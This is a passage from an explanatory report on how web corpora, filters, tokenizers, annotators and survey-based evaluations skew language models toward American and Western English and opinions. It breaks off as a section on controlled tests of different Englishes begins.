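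Datasets in some areas of NLP have diversified in language more than in others. In Tonneau and colleagues' survey of hate speech datasets, the English share fell from 100 percent in 2016 to 39 percent in 2023, as researchers built more datasets in Arabic and other languages. More language coverage doesn't help an English speaker in Lagos if the English data are still American and British.

The 93 percent refers to the makers of the datasets, and the people whose words they contain may live elsewhere. Counting by headquarters also assigns an American company's Beijing laboratory to the United States, whereas *AtlasNLP* would normally assign its papers to China. AI-written text makes it harder still to assign a dataset to one country. Longpre and colleagues found that it had become the fifth-largest source of tokens by 2024, and that the models used most often to generate it came mainly from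 OpenAI. A Beijing team that trains a system on ChatGPT's answers has produced a Chinese dataset from an American model's output. If the team doesn't specify a target population, *AtlasNLP* records no represented country for the dataset.

In 2025, authors in China made up about half of those at ACL. The audit by Longpre and colleagues ends in 2024, so it can't show whether datasets have also shifted toward China. Its main measure of concentration, the Gini coefficient, wouldn't reveal such a shift either, because it would stay the same if China and the United States exchanged places.

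## Training text, its filters and the American default

A language model's pretraining corpus can contain billions of web pages, and often the only record of a page's origin is its web address. Researchers who want to know whose writing went into a model therefore look for other evidence, such as server locations, website owners' descriptions of themselves and spellings such as "color" or "colour". They also study the filters, because developers discard most of the text they collect.

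### From the web to a corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The English part of FineWeb, an open corpus, covers crawls from mid-2013 to mid-2025 and has more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Developers typically build a corpus in four steps, each of which can leave some people out.

1. Crawling software follows links and copies the pages it finds. It misses people who write only in private messages or not online at all.
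2. A language classifier estimates how likely each page is to be English, and the developer drops pages below a cutoff. A page that mixes English with another language may score too low.
3. A quality filter removes or thins out text that looks poor. Some filters are simple rules about length, repetition and symbols. Others are classifiers that score a page by its resemblance to text the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia.
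4. A blocklist removes every page that contains a listed word, whatever the context.

A Lagos caterer's menu page might fail the second step if it is written in both English and Yoruba. An English-only version may still fail the third step because it is too short and has too many prices.

### What C4's blocklist removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first audits of a large web corpus, C4, which Google researchers had made from the April 2019 Common Crawl. C4's makers accepted a page as English only if a classifier was at least 99 percent sure. Of 1.1 billion English pages, 365 million survived the remaining filters, which included a blocklist of words. The blocklist removed about 30 million pages that had passed every other filter. Those pages were 8 percent of the pages that had passed the other filters but contained 21 percent of the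 text, presumably because a long page has more chances to include a listed word.

To estimate where the text came from, the researchers looked up the server locations of 175,000 random pages. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3 percent of them. India had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 percent as many, or about 27 pages. Dividing each country's share of the pages by its share of English speakers gives a ratio of about 2.6 for the United States, 0.2 for India and 0.002 for Nigeria.

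Nigeria's ratio is almost certainly too low, because many websites are hosted abroad. A Lagos newspaper on a server in Virginia counts as American. C4's largest source was Google's patent site, which translates foreign patents by machine, so some of the corpus's English was not written by English speakers. The corpus has 4,554 patents from Japan's patent office but only 747 from Britain's.

Dodge and colleagues then sorted pages by dialect, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the pages classed as African American English and 32 percent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those classed as White-aligned English. Part of the reason is that the list includes slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves.

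The blocklist explains little of African American English's scarcity in C4. A dialect model classified only 0.07 percent of the final pages as African American English, and the share would have been about 0.11 percent without the blocklist. Such pages were already scarce before the blocklist was applied, either because few were on the open web or because other filters had removed them. The model may also have missed many, since it was trained on tweets and web pages are usually more formal. It had only four categories, so it could not identify a page as Nigerian English.

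The list's compilers meant it to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it was too imprecise for choosing training text. In a sample of 100,000 blocked pages, only 31 percent belonged to groups that were largely sexual, while others concerned medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web text.

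### Whose writing passes for high quality

For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell "good" text from ordinary web pages. The good examples came from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. The filter gave each article a score from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that it was high quality.

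They matched 968 of the schools to data on their neighbourhoods and estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant. A school in a fully rural county scored 6.9 points lower on a 100-point scale than one in a fully urban county. Doubling local home values added 1 point, as did raising the share of adults with degrees by 17 percentage points. By these estimates, a school in a city where 60 percent of adults have degrees and homes cost $800,000 would score about 11 points higher than one in a fully rural county where 20 percent have degrees and homes cost $200,000.

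Subject matter had a larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Students in wealthy areas probably scored higher because they wrote more often in the style and on the subjects of the national press, not because the filter directly preferred those areas.

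High scores also had little to do with quality as people usually judge it. Reliable and unreliable news sites scored equally well. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and drama scored below amateur fan fiction. In 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiners' mark did.

The filter's results depend on the people behind its good examples, and information about them is patchy. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2016 Pew Research Center figures showing that 71 percent of Reddit users were male and 59 percent were aged 18 to 29. For Wikipedia, they report persistently few women editors, few editors from rural areas, and a small group who write most of the content. They give no ages for Wikipedia's editors and no nationalities for the contributors to either site. Seven of the ten people whom English Wikipedia mentions most often are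 American presidents, which hints at its editors' nationality.

Reddit's users influenced this corpus mainly by choosing links, while journalists wrote much of the text. In an open copy of the corpus, 1 percent of the websites supplied 75 percent of the documents. The BBC was the largest source, followed by the Guardian. Among the ten largest sources, three British sites had 289,000 documents and five American ones had 367,000. Britain has a fifth of America's population, so it was more over-represented relative to population.

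### Ten filters and the authors of websites

School newspapers are an unusual kind of text, and all of these were American. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on ordinary websites from around the world. The researchers found 10.3 million sites with an "about" page, used software to extract each owner's interests, occupation and country, and ran the filters on another page from the same site. The country labels were about 91 percent accurate. Because the filters score pages differently, the researchers usually compared them by looking at the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring tenths of pages.

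The quality classifiers mostly sorted pages by topic. One trained on pages linked on Reddit put 43 percent of game developers' pages in its top tenth and 31 percent of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth, which fits Reddit's user base of mainly young men at the time. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five model-based quality filters.

Geography mattered most for the language classifiers. One classifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as a page from Northern Europe. East Asian sites often list products and equipment, and all the language classifiers gave such pages low scores, but Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers adjusted for topic and length. Some of these pages contained a second language, while others were entirely in English but included names of local people, places and products that the classifiers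 misread as foreign text.

These gaps are probably larger in practice. Lucy and colleagues included only pages that a language classifier had already judged more likely than not to be English, which excluded the pages that mixed languages most. They also tested each filter alone, whereas developers apply several in a row.

The researchers unexpectedly found no significant link between a country's economic output and its pages' scores. Individuals' pages also survived more often than those of organisations, which the researchers had expected to do better because they have editors and budgets. Regional differences were small under one set of simple rules, from DeepMind's Gopher model, which removed 31 percent of East Asian pages and 26 percent of North American ones. Sub-Saharan Africa was not among the five regions worst affected by these rules. Filters can make a geographic skew worse, but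 most of the skew was already there before filtering.

### A 2026 audit of FineWeb

C4 comes from a single crawl in 2019. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) audited all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. It assigned regions using clues in web addresses, such as the ending ".ng" for Nigeria or a language setting.

The method gave no region to 74 percent of FineWeb's documents. British English was the largest labelled group, with 1.33 billion documents, but this doesn't mean that FineWeb has more British than American text, because British sites often end in ".uk", while most American sites use endings such as ".com" that name no country. Even the labels the researchers were most confident in matched the page's declared region only 41 percent of the time.

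The audit is more useful for showing how easily a sample can mislead. An earlier version used about one-fiftieth of the English text, and the whole Caribbean seemed to lack material on some cultural topics. In the full corpus, every region had at least 50 documents on each of 14 topics. Fifty is very few for a corpus of this size, and some regions had more than 100 times as much material as others. Many of the smaller combinations of language and region also depend on a few websites, and in about a third of all combinations, one site supplied more than half the documents.

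English pages from India and the United States covered noticeably different subjects, and the difference was almost as large as that between Arabic pages from Egypt and Morocco. Its size is uncertain because the software that sorted the topics agreed with human judges only 22 percent of the time. The finding is still some evidence that a large amount of American text can't fully replace Indian text.

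### Counting "color" and "colour"

Spelling offers a way round the missing addresses. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms. Most differ in spelling, such as "center" and "centre", and the rest are different words, such as "elevator" and "lift". For each pair they calculated

American share = American form's count ÷ (American form's count + British form's count)

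If "color" appears 750 times in a corpus and "colour" 250 times, the American share is 750 ÷ 1,000, or 75 percent.

They also built DiAlign, a tool that detects differences in grammar and phrasing. It breaks a text into overlapping sequences of two to five words and looks up how common each one is in American and in British books. "At the weekend" counts towards British English and "on the weekend" towards American. The tool gives larger differences more weight and labels the text with whichever variety has the higher total. It correctly labelled 93 percent of 1,500 short news passages from HuffPost and the BBC, though some of that accuracy could reflect the two outlets' house styles.

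American forms were ahead in all six pretraining corpora.

| Corpus | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary | Documents that DiAlign labels American |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (self-published novels) | 87% | 75% | 80% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 61% | 72% |
| C4 | 75% | 67% | 74% |
| RefinedWeb | 77% | 68% | 74% |
| RedPajama (sample) | 76% | 66% | 72% |
| Dolma (sample) | 77% | 68% | 75% |

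The same was true of 21 public sets of post-training data, where 76 percent of 28.9 million occurrences were American. The share ranged from 65 percent in Dolly, written by employees of the American company Databricks, to 90 percent in WizardLM's Evol-Instruct, generated by a language model. This contrast suggests that AI-written data may amplify the American lead, although OpenOrca, which also consists largely of AI-written answers, had only 72 percent.

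Some pairs are poor evidence. British writers use "check" for every sense except the bank document and "program" for software, and many use the "-ize" endings that Oxford University Press prefers. All of these count as American. Americans often write "catalogue" and use "lift" as a verb, which count as British. The counts ignore context, so they can't separate these uses.

Averaging across spelling pairs can overstate the American share because rare pairs count as much as common ones. Suppose a corpus has the 750 and 250 from the example above, plus 90 cases of "jewelry" and 10 of "jewellery". The average of the two pairs' shares is 82.5 percent, but only 76 percent of all the occurrences are American. In the post-training data, the average share across pairs was 89 percent, compared with 76 percent for all occurrences. The pretraining figures also seem to be averages over pairs, so the American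 share of occurrences in the pretraining text could be lower than the figures in the table.

### Whether three-quarters is too much

Nayeem and Rafiei call American English over-represented, but they don't compare its share with any population. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so if everyone in the two countries wrote the same amount, 83 percent of the forms would be American. C4's spelling is 75 percent American, which would give the United States a representation ratio of 0.9 and Britain 1.5. In this two-country comparison, only BookCorpus over-represents American spelling.

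The case that American spelling is over-represented depends on counting English speakers in the rest of the Commonwealth. British rule established British conventions in the schools, courts and newspapers of many countries, including India and Nigeria, and these conventions have largely remained. If India's 129 million English speakers and Nigeria's 117 million all used British forms, they and Britain's 64 million would total 310 million people, compared with 299 million in the United States. A proportional American share would then be 49 percent, and C4's ratio for American spelling would be about 1.5.

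This second baseline seems fairer for a product used worldwide, but it is only approximate. It assumes that Indians and Nigerians never use American forms and that they write as much English online as Americans do. It also leaves out countries such as Australia, where British spelling is standard, and the Philippines, where American spelling is. The data therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's, which is that American forms are over-represented relative to the world's English speakers. There is no sign that British people's own writing is scarce.

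### How tokenizers treat British words

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary from frequent strings of letters in a sample of text, so a common word may be a single token while a rarer one takes several. Users often pay by the token, and a model can handle only a limited number at once.

Nayeem and Rafiei counted the tokens that nine tokenizers needed for the matched forms. GPT-4's tokenizer averaged 2.73 tokens for the American spellings and 2.86 for the British ones, about 5 percent more. For vocabulary, the averages were 2.27 and 2.64, or 16 percent more for the British words. Across all nine tokenizers, British vocabulary took 13 to 19 percent more tokens. British spellings took 3 to 5 percent more with eight of them, while the Italian model Velvet's tokenizer showed no significant difference.

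Some of the gap may arise because British forms such as "jewellery" and "programme" are longer. The effect on users is tiny, because few words in a normal text are spelled differently in British and American English. If a 1,000-word letter contains 20 British spellings, GPT-4's tokenizer needs two or three extra tokens out of more than a thousand. The difference matters mainly as evidence of what text the tokenizer was trained on.

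Developers can pass this trace on by reusing one another's tokenizers, so a British developer can inherit American conventions without choosing them. The tokenizer of StableLM-2, from the British company Stability AI, splits all the American and British forms exactly as GPT-4's does, and the two share 100,256 tokens with the same ID numbers. The tokenizer of Llama 3.3, from the American company Meta, matches GPT-4's splits for 99 percent of the forms.

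Reuse can't be the whole explanation, because the tokenizers from DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France and the makers of Falcon3 in the United Arab Emirates have independent vocabularies and also need fewer tokens for American forms. A more likely common cause is that developers everywhere draw on much the same English web text.

### Which spelling a model expects

A model might still treat the two forms equally once it has read the tokens. To find out, Nayeem and Rafiei gave models pairs of short sentences such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", and measured

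prediction cost = −(sum of the log probabilities of the tokens) ÷ number of tokens

The comparison used only pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens, so extra tokens couldn't cause a difference in probability. It covered ten models, with one version from before post-training and one from after it in each of five families. All ten models assigned the British sentence a lower probability than the other sentence in every pair.

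The average gap before post-training ranged from 0.19 to 0.30 per token. In a five-token sentence, a gap of 0.19 makes the American version about 2.6 times as likely as the British one. A model that had learned that 75 percent of cases are American would give the American form three times the probability of the British one, which is a gap of 0.22 per token in a sentence of that length. The word counts could therefore roughly account for these gaps without any further bias in the model.

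After post-training, the gap was larger in all five families, at 0.23 to 0.42, and it nearly doubled for StableLM. The American lead in post-training data could be responsible, but post-training changes many things, and the study didn't retrain a model on balanced data to isolate the effect of the data. The sentences also give no hint of the writer's nationality, and a model might give "colour" a higher probability when the text includes "lorry" or "Manchester".

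### What models write by default

Nayeem and Rafiei asked ten models to answer 600 questions in about 50 words each. Half were Google searches from Natural Questions, and half came from ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They requested each answer once in "English" and once in "British English", then labelled the answers with DiAlign. The table shows the percentage labelled American for five of the models.

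| Model | Developer's country | Google searches, "English" | Google searches, "British English" | Reddit questions, "English" | Reddit questions, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 75% | 42% | 73% | 40% |
| Mistral-Small | France | 74% | 48% | 72% | 39% |
| Falcon3-7B | UAE | 74% | 66% | 66% | 63% |
| StableLM-2 | United Kingdom | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |

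By default, 69 to 79 percent of the answers to Google searches were American, whichever country the developer was in. Asking for British English lowered this to between 42 and 51 percent for the seven larger models but barely changed it for the three smallest, StableLM-2, Falcon3 and Velvet. These three may simply have been worse at following instructions, as StableLM-2's answers to the Google searches averaged 83 words despite a request for 50.

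Measurement error accounts for some of the remaining American answers. DiAlign's results on the news passages imply that it mislabels about 10 percent of British texts as American, so even entirely British answers wouldn't score zero. A 50-word answer may contain no word that differs between the two varieties, in which case the label depends on small differences in phrasing. The study also lacks British people's answers to the same questions, which would show how low a realistic score could be.

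All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may follow the request more reliably. The researchers also removed every question that contained one of the listed forms. This kept the questions from influencing the answers, but the test therefore can't show whether a chatbot adapts to a user who has already written "colour".

The study measures only American and British English. A chatbot that switched to flawless British English might still misunderstand a customer in Mumbai who wants to "prepone" a delivery, and measuring accuracy on such expressions requires a different kind of test. Nayeem and Rafiei suggest extending DiAlign to Indian English with a reference collection of Indian news and institutional websites. They advise against identifying Indian text by the ".in" ending alone. Results from Al Ghussin and colleagues support this advice, showing low agreement between web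 addresses and other signs of a page's region.

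## Whose judgments the labels and models reflect

To study whose judgments a system follows, researchers ask people in many places the same questions and compare their answers with a dataset's labels or a model's outputs. The questions are ones people disagree about, such as whether a joke is offensive or whether adults should obey their parents. Spelling and web addresses give clues about who wrote a model's training text, but they don't show whose judgments the system follows on such questions.

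### Volunteers from 87 countries

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) used 300 short descriptions of behaviour from Social Chemistry, a dataset about what is socially acceptable, and 300 posts from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset. Visitors to LabintheWild, a website that hosts online experiments, rated them. Instead of being paid, they saw how their answers compared with other people's and with an AI system's. By May 2023, 1,096 people from 87 countries had given 16,299 ratings.

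The researchers averaged each group's ratings of every example, then correlated the averages with the original labels and with GPT-4's answers. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no relationship. The table groups people by the country where they had lived longest, using the study's cultural regions.

| Group | Acceptability ratings | Social Chemistry labels | GPT-4 | Hate speech ratings | Dynahate labels | GPT-4 |
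|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 4,025 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Confucian (East Asian) | 528 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 154 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 387 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 116 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 234 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 65 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
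| College education | 4,489 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 2,383 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| High school | 2,183 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 908 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| PhD | 709 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 359 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| English as first language | 7,338 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 3,622 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Another first language | 2,157 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 1,020 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align best with young, white, college-educated people from English-speaking countries. Uneven group sizes make this less certain. People from English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per acceptability example, while Latin Americans supplied about one. An average of 28 ratings is much steadier than a single rating, so it tends to correlate better with labels and model predictions. With one rating per example, the English-speaking countries would have scored about 0.55 instead of 0.76, almost exactly the African-Islamic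 figure, according to a rough correction based on how often raters in the group agreed with one another.

The comparison by first language is more reliable because both groups are large. The same correction shrinks the gap from 0.14 to about 0.09 on the Social Chemistry labels and from 0.24 to about 0.13 on the Dynahate labels. For GPT-4, the gap nearly disappears on both tasks. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the labels align more closely with native speakers' judgments, but weak evidence that GPT-4 does.

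In Social Chemistry and Dynahate, the labels also correlated highly with the judgments of groups similar to the annotators. Social Chemistry's annotators were mostly white, college-educated American women in their thirties, and Dynahate's were mostly young, white British women.

### What annotators believe

Two people from the same country can judge the same post very differently. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The raters also answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

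On the prejudiced posts, Black raters gave an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59. Raters' scores on a scale of racist beliefs predicted their offensiveness ratings far better than race did. The correlation was −0.51, which accounts for about 26 percent of the variation between raters. Race accounts for about 1 percent, partly because only 13 percent of the raters were Black. Conservative raters found the prejudiced posts less offensive than liberal raters did, and the posts in African American English more offensive. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, gave weaker results in the same direction for racist beliefs.

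A developer could therefore recruit a panel with the right racial or national mix and still get skewed labels. The same probably applies outside the United States, but Sap and colleagues studied only Americans because racial and political attitudes vary so much between countries.

Newer models may not consistently agree with any one demographic group more than others when they label text. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash label four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, including the hate speech ratings from LabintheWild. They compared each model's label with each individual's, which avoids the problem of unequal averages. The models agreed slightly less often with white people, men and college graduates on the LabintheWild data, but more often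 with white people on the offensiveness data. The largest differences were about 5 percent. Disagreement among annotators about a text predicted a model's agreement with them much better than their demographics did. The study did not compare countries, and it put all non-white annotators in one group.

### Who rates chatbots' answers

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters whose preferences developers use in post-training. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Each person wrote an opening message, rated replies from up to four models on a sliding scale and continued the conversation with their favourite.

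The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7B placed seven positions higher among participants in Africa, Llama-7B seven lower among those in Asia, and PaLM 2 four lower among those in the United States. Random samples of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings, so chance may explain some of these shifts.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everyone in the American sample. All-male panels tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Panels of 100 white people slightly raised average satisfaction compared with representative panels, but left non-white people worse off. Even the most popular model was the favourite of only 45 percent of those who saw it beside three others.

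The recruiting platform limits who can take part. Santy and colleagues report that most workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, are in the United States or India. Kirk and colleagues used Prolific, whose workers outside Britain and the United States are heavily concentrated in Europe and North America. They set quotas for 33 countries to offset this, but their participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

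Developers sometimes disclose where their own raters live. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the people who rated answers for one Anthropic model were mainly North Americans, with demographics roughly matching the US census. This covers a single model from 2023 and doesn't show who rates answers for the models of 2026. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, but pay in research studies doesn't indicate what companies pay. Developers also get some of their feedback from sites such as Reddit or from language models instead of paid raters.

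### Scoring the similarity of opinions

Opinion polls offer a more systematic comparison, because pollsters have already put the same questions to carefully chosen samples. Researchers give a model the same multiple-choice questions and compare its answers with the public's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, use this measure for each question:

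similarity = 1 − W ÷ (N − 1)

N is the number of options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the least movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other, counted in steps between neighbouring options.

Suppose a question asks how much people trust newspapers and offers four options. Country A's answers run from high trust to low, and Country B's run the other way.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Similarity to A | Similarity to B |
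|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1 | 0.67 |
| Country B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.67 | 1 |
| Model that always gives one answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Model that answers at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 | 0.83 |

To match the first model, 40 percent of Country A's people would have to move one step from "a great deal", 20 percent one step from "not much" and 10 percent two steps from "not at all". W is therefore 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the similarity is 1 − 0.8 ÷ 3 = 0.73.

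The model that answers at random scores higher with both countries, so a high score can simply mean that a model spreads its answers out. Comparing one model's scores for different groups is more informative, and here only the first model scores higher with Country A than with the other country.

### The first surveys of models

Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls to nine models and compared their answers with those of 60 US groups. On most topics, the models differed from the general public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. All the models matched some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons.

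Training on human feedback changed which groups the models matched best. Ada, an early OpenAI model without this training, scored 0.82 for its match with moderates, 0.81 with very conservative people and 0.79 with very liberal people. Text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, scored 0.71, 0.66 and 0.71. Its more decisive answers may partly explain why all three scores fell. For example, it gave President Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. But decisiveness alone doesn't explain why the score fell most for very conservative people.

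Durmus and colleagues extended the method to countries, using 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs in many countries. The Anthropic model's answers were closest to public opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers closest to those of that language's speakers.

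Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country worked better, but it could produce a caricature. About 31 percent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, the same share as among Americans. When asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74 percent. It gave "morally acceptable" 0.5 percent, although 42 percent of Russians had chosen it.

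*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,000 answers to each World Values Survey question from a GPT model, which *Measuring the Machine* (2026) identifies as GPT-3.5, and compared the average answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. Answers from the United States and Uruguay were closest to the model's, and those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest. Across the 49 nations with the necessary data, similarity to the model fell as cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of −0.70.

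Similarity also rose with income per person (a correlation of 0.85), so this evidence can't separate being Western from being rich. On some dimensions of the data, the model's answers were unlike those of any nation, so they did not simply match a typical American's.

### Whether newer models show the same pattern

The Western lean has persisted, although evidence on the newest models is thinner. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten survey questions on subjects such as religion, abortion and trust. They placed the answers on a cultural map with one axis running from values centred on survival to values centred on self-expression. All ten models that answered enough questions, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four Chinese models, fell in the self-expression half, as five GPT models had in a 2024 study. But this result is coarse because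 it only places the models in one half of the map, and most of the models were small or old.

Atari's team also got largely the same results when they repeated their analysis with newer models and with questions in Spanish, according to the technology news site IT Brief Australia.

Studies of models from different countries disagree. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that the Chinese model Qwen closely matched Chinese values on every dimension tested, while DeepSeek, also Chinese, differed on several. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the countries whose opinions were closest to DeepSeek-R1's also resembled one another, which suggested that the model gives something like an average view. A country can therefore rank high in alignment with a model because its opinions are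 common internationally rather than because its people supplied the training data.

Current models can adjust their answers when a prompt names a country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 on 101 questions in seven languages. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from a given country would answer cut its average distance from that country's survey results from 0.34 to 0.27, where 0 is a perfect match. Claude improved by only 0.02. Changing the language without naming a country slightly worsened the match for three of the four models.

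The remaining distance overstates how much information the models lack, because each prompt produced one answer while a population gives many. In the newspaper example, even the best single answer for Country A is 0.27 away from its people's answers. A model may also have information about a country's opinions that it doesn't use by default. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 40 countries. The models were better at placing countries than at tracking how their values had changed.

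Models seem to adjust less to groups within a country. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing the whole demographic identity in a prompt about American opinion changed a model's answers by less than 2 percent of their error. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examined the models that score answers during post-training and found that ranking US groups by their agreement with each model gave a similar order for all of them. The similarity suggests a shared source of skew but doesn't identify it.

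### Unstable answers

Critics object that a multiple-choice answer may not be a stable property of a model. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites earlier work by Röttger and colleagues showing that such answers can change with small variations in the prompt and differ from what a model writes freely. Nguyen and Ahmad measured the instability by repeating questions and changing the prompt's tone and description of the respondent:

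noise ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across rewordings) ÷ spread between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings of the question. Changing only the tone moved one model 2.4 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries.

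This is a serious problem for ranking models or naming the country that a model most resembles, but less of a problem for the finding of a common Western lean. The ratio divides by the differences between models, so it rises when models agree, as they would if they shared a bias. On average, the changes of tone also pushed models further from the middle, towards self-expression.

Researchers can also test models' values by asking for advice instead of multiple-choice answers. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (family and community first) to 5 (the individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. The gap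 was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but advice for Japan was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers.

The direction of this result is more credible than its size, because the two scoring models' ratings agreed only moderately and a survey answer about divorce isn't on the same scale as advice about a marriage. If a model gave everyone identical advice, the gap would be largest in the least individualist country. Nigeria's figure is therefore evidence that the advice adapted too little, not that the models gave Nigerians more individualist advice than they gave others.

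### What a national average leaves out

If half a country answers "a great deal" and half answers "not at all", the average falls in the middle, though nobody gave that answer. Atari and colleagues compared averages, so their method can't detect such a split. Durmus and colleagues compared the full spread of answers, but they acknowledge that treating a country as one population still hides who holds which view. A model could match India's overall answers while reflecting the views of urban graduates on one subject and rural voters on another.

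Models also tend to give less varied answers than people do. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that answers from a prompted "typical person" fell in the Catholic European part of the cultural map, and that generated answers were much more concentrated than human ones. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1 percent when asked whether that or a good democracy matters more. In the United States, 41 percent of people chose a strong economy, as did 49 percent in Turkey and 83 percent in Russia. The model was therefore far from American opinion on this question, even though the United States was among its closest matches overall.

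### Whether a model should match public opinion

Santurkar and colleagues warn developers against treating their scores as a target. A model can't match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and matching some populations perfectly would mean reproducing their racism. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, in *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, therefore test models' answers against human rights principles as well as Western survey results. Kirk and colleagues add that people may prefer things that harm them or others. When they asked participants how important it was for a chatbot to reflect their values, the answers averaged 54 out of 100 and varied widely.

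These objections are reasons against making a model's answers match polls, but surveys can still reveal a skew that the developer didn't intend. A chatbot that presents one side of a moral dispute as the obvious answer misleads users in Lagos, whether or not most Nigerians are right. It could describe the disagreement instead, and a survey would help check whether that description is accurate.

For hate speech, the average opinion may be the wrong standard even within one country. The people a post attacks often understand its meaning and harm better than others do. Sap and colleagues found that raters with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, so averaging everyone's ratings lets those beliefs influence what is labeled as abuse. A developer who wants to protect the people targeted would need to give their judgments more weight than their share of the population would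 give them.

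## Controlled tests of models on different Englishes

A controlled test keeps a message's meaning the same and changes only the variety of English. The delivery company could write many pairs of messages such as "Please deliver my parcel earlier" and "Kindly prepone my parcel", give both versions to its system and calculate

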